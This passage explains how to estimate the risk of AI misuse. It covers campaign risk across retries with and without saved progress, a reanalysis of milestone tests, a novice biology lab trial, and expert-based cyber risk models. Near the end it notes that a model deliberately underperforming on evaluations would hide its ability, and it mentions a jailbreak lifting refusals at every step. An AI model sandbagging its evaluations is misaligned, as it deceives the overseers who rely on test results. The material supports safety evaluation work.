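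How much recovery matters in a dangerous task therefore depends on the feedback the model gets. A model attacking a network can see immediately that a password doesn't work and try something else, but it may get no sign that it has spent an hour on the wrong machine. A novice following a laboratory protocol may not discover an early mistake until the experiment fails weeks later. Evaluators will overstate how often a model recovers if they give it more feedback than it would get in a real attack, and they will miss recovery altogether if they end each run at the first failed step.

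## Retries, saved progress and what a record of failures proves

An attacker who can keep trying cares about campaign risk, the chance that the model finishes the task at least once in all the attempts they can make. The earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives that chance only if every try starts from scratch, but later tries often build on earlier progress. For example, an intruder who has found a working password usually doesn't have to find it again after failing at the next step.

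In an October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how campaign risk depends on the progress a failure erases. They measure a campaign in step attempts, each of which is one try at the next step. A success moves the model forward. Under full reset, any failure sends the model back to the start, so it has to pass all the steps in a row. With saved progress, a failure only uses up one attempt, and the model tries the same step again.

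### Four steps at 10% each

Suppose a task has four steps, the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, and the campaign allows 100 step attempts.

Under full reset, most runs end at the first step. A run uses 1.11 step attempts on average, so the budget allows about 90 runs. Each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all four steps, so the campaign succeeds about 0.9% of the time.

With saved progress, the model needs any four successes among the 100 attempts. It should get about ten, and the chance of getting at least four is about 99%.

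Many tasks fall between these extremes because they save progress only at certain points. The table uses the same four steps.

| Where the task saves progress | Chance of finishing within 100 step attempts | Average step attempts needed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 11,110 |
| After step 1 only, or after step 3 only | 8% | 1,120 |
| After step 2 only | 23% | 220 |
| After every step | 99% | 40 |

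A checkpoint in the middle helps more than one near either end, because most of the attempts are spent on the longest stretch without a checkpoint. Passing three steps in a row takes 1,110 attempts on average, compared with 110 for two in a row.

The last column is a measure of cost. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues that a success rate alone gives an incomplete picture and proposes also measuring the expected cost per success. At one dollar per step attempt, a model with these step rates finishes the task for $40 on average if it keeps its progress after a failure and for $11,110 if every failure erases it.

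Saved progress can let even a very unreliable model succeed eventually. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation that keeps its state as the model acts, one model had 468 commands rejected for choosing an invalid site before it succeeded with 7, a success rate of about 1.5%. If each rejection had erased the earlier successes, the model would have needed seven successes in a row, which would almost never happen at that rate.

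### Approximations for rare success

If B is the number of step attempts, k the number of steps and p the success rate at each, the chance of finishing is approximately

full reset: Bp^k

saved progress: (Bp)^k / k!

Under full reset, a run of k consecutive successes can begin at almost any of the B attempts, and each run has probability p^k. With saved progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, so there are about B^k / k! ways to place them, and each again contributes about p^k.

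Both formulas work only when the budget is large, step rates are low and finishing is rare. The first requires Bp^k to be small, and the second requires the same of Bp. In the example, the first gives 1%, close to the true 0.9%. The second gives 10^4 / 24, or 417, which can't be a probability. It fails because Bp is 10, so the model is likely to succeed at far more steps than it needs.

If the step rates were 0.1% instead, Bp would be 0.1 and the second formula would give 4.2 in a million. The exact figure would be 3.6 in a million. Under full reset, the chance would be about 1 in 10 billion.

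While success is rare, doubling the budget doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by 16 for a four-step task with saved progress. An evaluator who wrongly assumes full reset for such a task, and extrapolates from a small budget to one ten times as large, will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

### Forty failures at "Implement paper"

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to published results from DeepMind, which tried the milestone method on tasks including "Implement paper". On that task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones.

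DeepMind's Bayesian calculation put the chance of completing one full run below 1 in 2,700, but it did not cover campaigns of repeated attempts. The reanalysis examines how many attempts a campaign could include before the record of failures is no longer enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk is at most 1%.

If the step rates are p₁ to p₄, the chance of forty failures is

(1 − p₁)^10 × (1 − p₂)^10 × (1 − p₃)^10 × (1 − p₄)^10

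The method considers every set of step rates for which this is at least 2.5% and finds the one with the highest campaign risk. If all four rates are equal, each can be at most 8.8%.

Ten failures at one milestone, taken alone, are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%. But the four milestones' rates can't all be that high, because forty failures would then be extremely unlikely. Considering all forty failures together lowers the upper limit on the success rate of a full run from about 0.9% (0.31^4) to 0.006%, or 1 in 16,600.

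| What a failure erases | Unit | Largest campaign with risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | Step attempts | 185 |
| All progress | Complete runs | 166 |
| Nothing | Step attempts | 10 |

A short formula gives 169 step attempts under full reset. It counts the places where an unbroken sequence of four could begin but does not account for the attempts that failed runs use up. The higher figure comes from an exhaustive computer search, which the researchers checked with a separate program but did not formally verify. With equal step rates, the risk is already slightly above 1% at 186 attempts.

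With saved progress, the risk at those rates is about 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11. Ten attempts is a very short campaign for a four-step task, since four of them must succeed. Over 185 attempts, the model would finish more than 99.9% of the time. The same forty failures are therefore compatible with a risk of about 1% or with near-certain success, depending on how many attempts the model gets, which the test did not measure.

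Evaluators therefore need to work out which rule fits the threat. Files a model has written usually stay on disk after a later failure, so a software task like "Implement paper" is probably closer to saved progress. An attack on a network may be closer to full reset if defenders notice each failure and shut the intruder out completely. If the evaluator can't tell, the saved-progress figure is the cautious choice, because losing progress never makes the task easier in this model.

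### Other routes to the goal

These limits hold only if the model has to pass every milestone in order. Højmark and colleagues showed in their tests how often this condition fails, even on short sequential tasks.

Missing a route matters more in a campaign than in a single run. If the listed route succeeds in at most 1 run in 16,600 but an unlisted one works in 1 in 1,000, the unlisted route alone gives the attacker a 15% chance of success over 166 runs. More tests of the listed milestones wouldn't reveal the unlisted route, so the evaluator would need full runs as well.

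A full reset also has to remove anything the model saved during earlier attempts. A model that loses its access to a network may still have notes on the network's layout. Those notes may not count as a step, but they can make every step easier on the next attempt.

### Do prepared starts show what happens in use?

The reanalysis also assumes that a model's chance of passing a step in use never exceeds the rate measured from prepared starts. This has to hold after every possible history, including any number of failures and any help from a user. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it the transport assumption, and they stress that the tests don't check it.

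Small underestimates of a model's success rate multiply across steps. If the real rate at each of four steps is 1.5 times the tested rate, the campaign risk is about five times as high as the tests imply, as long as success remains rare. If the real rates are double the tested rates, the risk is about 16 times as high under the same condition.

A model could do better in real use than in the test because it learns from its failures. Ten separate runs from prepared starting points measure how it does on a fresh attempt, so they can't show how it would do on an eleventh attempt after reading ten error messages. It may also do better when it has done the earlier steps itself and knows the details of its own work.

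Retries can also go worse than first attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) considers agents whose earlier failures remain in their context and affect later attempts. If the first try at a whole task succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the chance of success within K tries is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first try, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries depends heavily on the later ones. That chance is 89% if each later try also succeeds 20% of the time, 69% if each succeeds 10% of the time, and 97% if the model learns enough to succeed 30% of the time. An evaluator who measured only first tries would report 20% in all three cases.

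In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested small Qwen models on harmless table-processing tasks with 16 required operations. Progress was saved, so a rejected call used up one of the 32 allowed calls but left earlier results intact. The researchers also tested prepared starts by restoring correct intermediate states and measuring how often the model chose the right next action.

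An 8-billion-parameter model with no training on these tasks chose correctly 55.8% of the time from the fifth operation onwards. If each call had succeeded independently at that rate, the model would have finished about 80% of the tasks within 32 calls, but it finished none of the 20. When the display hid the contents of irrelevant tables, its accuracy rose to 91.3% and it finished 16 of 20, although with independent retries at that rate it would have finished nearly all of them.

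The models always chose their most probable output, so a model could easily repeat the call that had just failed. The average also combines operations the model nearly always got right with ones it may always have got wrong, where extra attempts don't help. The prepared starts therefore suggested more success than the model achieved, which for a safety evaluator is an error on the cautious side. An attacker could narrow that gap by varying the prompt or sampling less predictable outputs, which would make each retry more like a fresh attempt.

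The transport assumption is therefore safest when test conditions favour the model. Evaluators can start the model from a prepared state at least as good as one it would reach itself, let it retry with feedback, and give it the tools and advice a determined user would supply. They are still judging that these conditions are favourable enough, and the record of failures can't confirm that judgement.

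### A hidden cause shared by the steps

Accurate average success rates can still give the wrong campaign risk. In the earlier two-step example, one hidden factor, favourable with probability r, decides both steps, so the model finishes with probability r instead of the r² found by multiplying the two steps' average success rates.

The transport assumption fails at the second step. If the first attempt succeeded, the factor must be favourable, so the next attempt is certain to succeed, whatever the average success rate at that step.

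Suppose the evaluator tests each of the two steps ten times and sees only failures. The upper bound on r is then 16.8% at 97.5% confidence. Someone who assumed independence would conclude that the chance of finishing in two attempts was at most 2.8%, when it could be as high as 16.8%.

If a hidden factor like this controlled all four milestones of "Implement paper", the forty failures would allow r to be as high as 8.8%. The model could then complete the task in the minimum of four attempts 8.8% of the time, so the record couldn't support a 1% limit for any campaign of four or more attempts. To support that limit, the evaluator would need 368 failures, the same number as for full runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work on software reliability by Bishop and Povyakalo, who similarly concluded that testing components separately may give no advantage over testing the whole system if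 the components can depend on one another in any way.

A shared cause could be as ordinary as a fault in the test software that makes every attempt fail, or a missing skill that several steps need. A model might also refuse the whole task, so that one jailbreak would raise its success rate at every step. In each case, the forty failures provide much less evidence than forty independent tests would.

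Testing more steps doesn't solve this problem and can hide it. Ten failures at each of six independent steps would support a campaign of 222,455 attempts under full reset, compared with 169 for four steps by the same formula. But if an evaluator gets six steps by splitting two difficult steps out of four, and both halves of each need the same skill, most of that increase isn't real.

### How many tests to run

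Under the reanalysis's assumptions, extra tests are much more useful if failures erase progress. The table gives the largest campaign that a record of only failures supports for a four-step task, again with a 1% risk limit and 97.5% confidence. The full-reset figures use the short formula, so the second row shows 169 instead of 185.

| Failures at each step | Step attempts covered, full reset | Step attempts covered, saved progress |
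|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest per-step success rate consistent with the record. Under full reset, the four rates multiply, so the risk falls by a factor of about 16, or the campaign can be about 16 times as long at the same risk. With saved progress, the risk depends on Bp, so halving p only allows B to double.

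An evaluator can also start from the campaign they are worried about and work out how many tests they need. To cover 100 step attempts, they would need 9 failures at each step under full reset and 111 with saved progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that a campaign of a million attempts, with a risk limit of 0.01%, would take about 1,200 tests in total under full reset and 16 million with saved progress. Nobody could run 16 million tests of a long task, so for a campaign this large with saved progress, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as a limit on how many attempts the developer lets a user make.

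The required number also depends on the risk limit. Under full reset, ten failures at each step support 19 attempts at a limit of 0.1%, 169 at 1% and 1,663 at 10%. With saved progress, they support 6, 10 and 20 attempts at the same limits.

### Which steps to test

Under either extreme rule, evaluators should divide the tests about equally among the steps, but checkpoints change this. Suppose a four-step task saves progress only after step 3, each step succeeds 1% of the time, and the campaign has 1,000 step attempts. The model has about a 0.1% chance of passing the first three steps in a row. If it does, it will usually have enough attempts left to pass step 4, which takes 100 on average.

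Showing that step 4 usually fails therefore does little to limit the risk, and most of the tests should go to the first three steps. In general, tests should go to the stretches between checkpoints that the model is still unlikely to complete within the budget. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes very small and the budget very large, any plan that uses as few tests as possible must divide them equally among the steps in those stretches. A stretch that the model has a moderate chance of completing needs a smaller share. In one of their examples with a checkpoint after step 3, step 4 should get about half as many tests as each other step.

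Some tasks also include scripted steps that always succeed. These steps need no tests, but under full reset the attacker must spend attempts after each failure repeating any that came before it. For a six-step task in which only the second, third and fourth steps can fail, accounting for the repeated first step lowers the required number of tests from 78 to 63 for a campaign of 100 attempts.

### When one test succeeds

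Evaluators have to choose the steps and the number of tests before they see any results. They also can't use these limits if even one test succeeds. They then need a different calculation to tell whether the campaign is dangerous, because a success alone doesn't show that it is.

This will happen often with models that are only slightly capable. If a model has a 1% success rate at each step, forty tests have a 33% chance of at least one success. Under full reset, such a model has about a 2 in a million chance of finishing a four-step task within 185 attempts, so the method would fail to clear a very safe model a third of the time. The plans with the fewest tests are designed for a model that fails every time, and the preprint leaves the best plan for other models as an open problem. It also doesn't count the work of building the prepared starts, which may take more effort than any other part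 of testing a late step.

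## From step scores to estimates of real-world risk

Milestone estimates and campaign limits describe what an AI model does in a test. Real harm also depends on whether people can use the model's help, how many try, and how much damage a successful attempt does. With biological weapons, people would have to do the laboratory work themselves, so the most direct evidence comes from trials in real laboratories. Such trials are rare, and most have been small or short.

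### A trial with nine completions

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The mid-2025 models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

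The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three of a set of linked tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA) and virus production. Four people in the AI group did so, compared with five in the internet group. The counts for single tasks in the table follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio | 95% interval |
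|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Main outcome (three tasks) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

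There were so few completions that two more in the AI group would have reversed the result, raising the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The interval includes both a fall of three quarters and an increase of more than two and a half times.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 350 people in each group.

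A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the models gave no help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude an effect large enough to matter, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial's interval excludes a fivefold uplift for these novices and these models, but not a doubling.

The number of completions also depends on the pass marks. After the trial, but before they knew which group each result came from, the researchers lowered the mark for virus production to match what laboratory staff could achieve. Under the original mark, the number of completions would have been the same or lower.

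### What the single tasks add

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days sooner. But among all participants, the difference in success rates was not statistically significant on any task.

To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It gives each task its own effect but pulls the estimates towards one another, and it allows for some people being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI help multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. (The interval for the main outcome has the same upper end by coincidence.)

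This estimate makes a modest benefit more likely than none, and a very large average benefit unlikely, but it can't replace the planned outcome. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished, whereas registering an outcome in advance prevents anyone from picking the most favourable analysis later. The estimate also includes pipetting and RNA measurement, which are not part of the three-task sequence. Most importantly, it measures the average success rate on single tasks, which can rise even if no more people succeed at all three.

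The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last step of the cloning task. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Another analysis used only the furthest step each person reached, and found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI help took people further.

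Participants could get further in a task without getting past the difficult part. In cloning, the AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate, because the models often gave wrong answers. A score that counted steps would show progress here even though the models were not solving the problem that stopped most people.

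### Multiplying uplift across tasks

In the statistical model, AI help multiplies success on the three-task sequence by an estimated 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task figure of 1.4 gives 2.7 instead, and cubing the ends of its interval gives 0.4 and 18. These cubed figures are not estimates from the trial and only illustrate how quickly the uncertainty grows across tasks.

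The upper ratio of 18 is impossible here, since 18 times the internet group's completion rate would be 118%. Even a ratio of 1.4 is too high for some tasks. In pipetting, 78% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have been higher than 1.29.

Cubing both ends of the interval also assumes that if the models help more than expected on one task, they do so on all three. If the three effects varied independently, the interval for the product would be roughly 0.9 to 8. An uplift of 1.4 per task becomes 5.4 over five tasks and 29 over ten, so an analyst who divides the same work into more steps can't keep using 1.4 for each.

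Uplift does multiply correctly if each ratio compares conditional step rates:

uplift for the sequence = uplift at step 1 × uplift at step 2 given step 1 × …

This calculation works for the trial because people could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Cloning can come last because its order doesn't matter.

| Stage | Internet group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
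| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Virus production, among those who passed cell culture | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 1.23 |
| Cloning, among those who passed both | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0.51 |
| All three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

Multiplying the ordinary ratios for the three tasks (1.25, 0.85 and 1.54) gives 1.6, twice the true figure. Part of the error is double counting, since more people in the AI group produced a virus partly because more of them had passed cell culture, so the 1.54 already includes some of the 1.25. The rest arises because most of those who produced a virus in the internet group had also completed the cloning, while most of those in the AI group had not. With nine people in one group and 14 in the other, that difference could easily be chance.

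The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Multiplying the single-task rates predicts one or two completions in each group, or about two after allowing for the rule about cell culture. The actual numbers were five and four. Hong and colleagues partly expected this and planned the trial assuming a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production. Without that assumption, their planned completion rate for the internet group would have been 13% instead of 18.8%.

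### Risk models built from attack steps

An uplift ratio alone doesn't show how much extra harm to expect, because that also depends on how often people already succeed and how many attempts they make. An uplift of 2.7 adds 11 successes per 100 attempts if people already succeed 6.6% of the time, but fewer than two per 100,000 attempts if they succeed once in 100,000.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these quantities. For a given kind of attack, they calculate

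expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, succeed 4% of the time and do $200,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $4 million a year. If AI models increase the number of groups to 120, the attempts to ten and the chance of success to 6%, the expected harm rises to $14.4 million. The harm is 3.6 times as high although the chance of success has risen by half, so an evaluator who measured only whole-task success would miss most of the increase.

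A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The study takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving through a network. A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Each step either succeeds or fails.

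The researchers first use historical rates, case studies and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues tested the review by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test covered only one reviewer's ability to spot deliberate errors in a familiar subject.

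### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

To add the effect of AI, the researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. They ask experts to imagine a model that can solve everything up to a particular task, and to estimate the probability that an attacker with that model would succeed at a given step. The estimates form a table that converts a benchmark result into a probability of success at each step. When a new model comes out, an analyst can look up its result in the table without asking the experts again.

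The cyber study uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether models can find, exploit or fix real software vulnerabilities. Neither benchmark covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts have to guess what success at technical tasks implies about social engineering. The method also assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which is often untrue.

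Risk estimates also depend on what counts as solving a task. Murray and colleagues tell experts to assume that the model succeeds at the task more than nine times in ten. In the cyber study's risk models, the hardest task an AI model can complete in a single try determines its capability level. A model that succeeds at a task half the time has an even chance of completing it in one try, so its capability level can overstate its reliability.

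Experts estimate each value twice, with a group discussion in between. Each time they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those limits. The researchers turn these answers into probability distributions and sample from them many times to get a range for the total risk.

Turning benchmark results into risk estimates takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, one for each combination of ten quantities and five benchmark tasks. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only this scenario. One expert's estimate was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

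To cover more scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but multiplying ten estimates that are each 6% too low gives a product that is 46% too low. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were as much as 70% lower than the human ones. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's, so if the human experts are right, the estimates for the other scenarios may understate the risk.

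The cyber study found that the AI systems available in 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but it advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The laboratory trial supports that caution. Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Given the small sample, the prediction for the internet group is compatible with the result, but the prediction for the AI group was more than five times the actual rate and well outside its margin of error.

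### Where the risk models assume independence

The risk models multiply probabilities across steps. Experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one has succeeded, rather than in isolation. The cyber study argues that conditioning on only the previous step is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails overall.

That is correct if success at the previous step means every earlier step succeeded too. An expert who pictures an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps will estimate the right rate, but one who thinks only about the previous step may not. In the earlier example of strong and weak runs, conditioning on just the previous step gives a success rate of 23% for the whole task, when the true rate is 30%.

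Some steps can be done in several ways, and here the risk models do assume independence. Murray and colleagues use an AND rule if an attacker needs every technique, an OR rule if any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, and a CHOICE rule if trying one rules out the others. The table shows the results for two techniques with success rates of 30% and 50%. In the last column, the second technique works whenever the first does, perhaps because both depend on the same weakness in the target.

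| Rule | If independent | If both depend on the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 15% | 30% |
| OR | 65% | 50% |
| CHOICE | 30% or 50% | 30% or 50% |

When a shared cause affects both techniques, assuming independence underestimates the risk if the attacker needs both, and overestimates it if either is enough. A long attack can contain both kinds of step, so an analyst has to examine its structure to tell whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

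The OR rule covers only the listed techniques. Engineers often add a small "leak" probability to allow for routes nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so their method, like the milestone method, misses successes that come by an unlisted route.

The risk models also leave out the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose it is equally likely that 200 people make one attempt each and 10% succeed, or that 50 people do and 2% succeed. The expected number of successes is 10.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 7.5.

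Murray and colleagues represent dependence between steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect others. If attacker skill affects several steps, the analyst can make it a common "parent" of all of them. The benchmark result is already a common parent, because a more capable model raises the probabilities of many steps together. If the cause of the dependence is unknown, a statistical tool called a copula can link the steps without changing their individual probabilities. The researchers didn't use copulas in their cyber work because they wanted to keep it simple.

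Each simulated outcome uses a single expert's answers for every step, which preserves one kind of dependence between the estimates. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of three steps and another gives 60%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%. Averaging their answers for each step first would give 40% cubed, or 6.4%, and would hide the possibility that the second expert is right about all three steps.

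A shared error in testing could matter more than any of these choices. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every step that relies on the benchmark will look harder for the model than it is. This would affect every scenario at once, and Murray and colleagues expect that it could dominate all other sources of error.

### Whole-sequence or step-based thresholds

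A developer has to decide what result counts as crossing a danger threshold. One option is to require evidence that people or models can complete the whole sequence. Another is to set a warning level for performance on the hardest steps, which could be reached before anyone has completed the sequence.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best argument for requiring a complete sequence, though they don't propose it themselves. They chose AI models with strong results on biology benchmarks, but those results didn't translate into more completions. A threshold based on the benchmarks could have led evaluators to judge the models dangerous, even though novices couldn't turn the models' abilities into practical success. Even the nine completions overstate what the participants could have done alone, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and didn't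 require anyone to join the tasks into a single process. People who attempted virus production, for instance, received the DNA they needed, which was a kind of prepared start.

Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about tests in which experts try to get a model to produce dangerous material. These tests usually end once the model produces the harmful text, so they don't measure whether a user could do anything with it. Counting critical failures in written plans goes a little further, but nobody carries out the plans.

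The argument for step-based levels starts with bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back. Murray and colleagues want risk models to identify these steps so that developers and defenders can concentrate on them. They describe a related approach by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 cyber incidents, asked experts which steps take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Halving the resources needed for a step that takes 40% of the total saves an attacker 20% overall, while halving a 2% step saves only 1%.

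The laboratory trial also shows why bottlenecks matter. If everyone in the AI group had succeeded at cloning and nothing else had changed, 14 people would have completed the sequence instead of four, but if everyone had succeeded at cell culture instead, the number would still have been four. A model that solved the cloning problem could therefore raise the completion rate sharply, and testing cloning directly would show this much sooner than another eight-week trial.

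Slowness is a serious problem for whole-sequence evidence. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials with people but accept that nobody can repeat a large one for every release. They suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set level. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to warn early.

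The main weakness of step-based levels is that setting them requires knowing which steps are hardest. In the pilot simulations for the laboratory trial, the success rate for cloning was 58.5% in the internet group and 85.5% in the AI group, which would have made it the easiest of the three core tasks for both. The actual rates were 18% and 16%. A developer relying on those simulations would probably have set the warning level at a different step.

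Murray and colleagues propose eventually replacing both kinds of threshold with a limit on expected harm. Aviation has a similar limit: American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft makers have long records of failures to calculate from, while the AI risk models still depend on experts' guesses about attacks that have rarely or never happened.

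For now, whole-sequence trials may be most useful for finding the steps where people fail. Evaluators can then test each new model on those steps and repeat the trial when a model does substantially better on them. A trial with few completions shouldn't outweigh a warning from the step tests unless its interval excludes the smallest dangerous uplift, as in an equivalence test.
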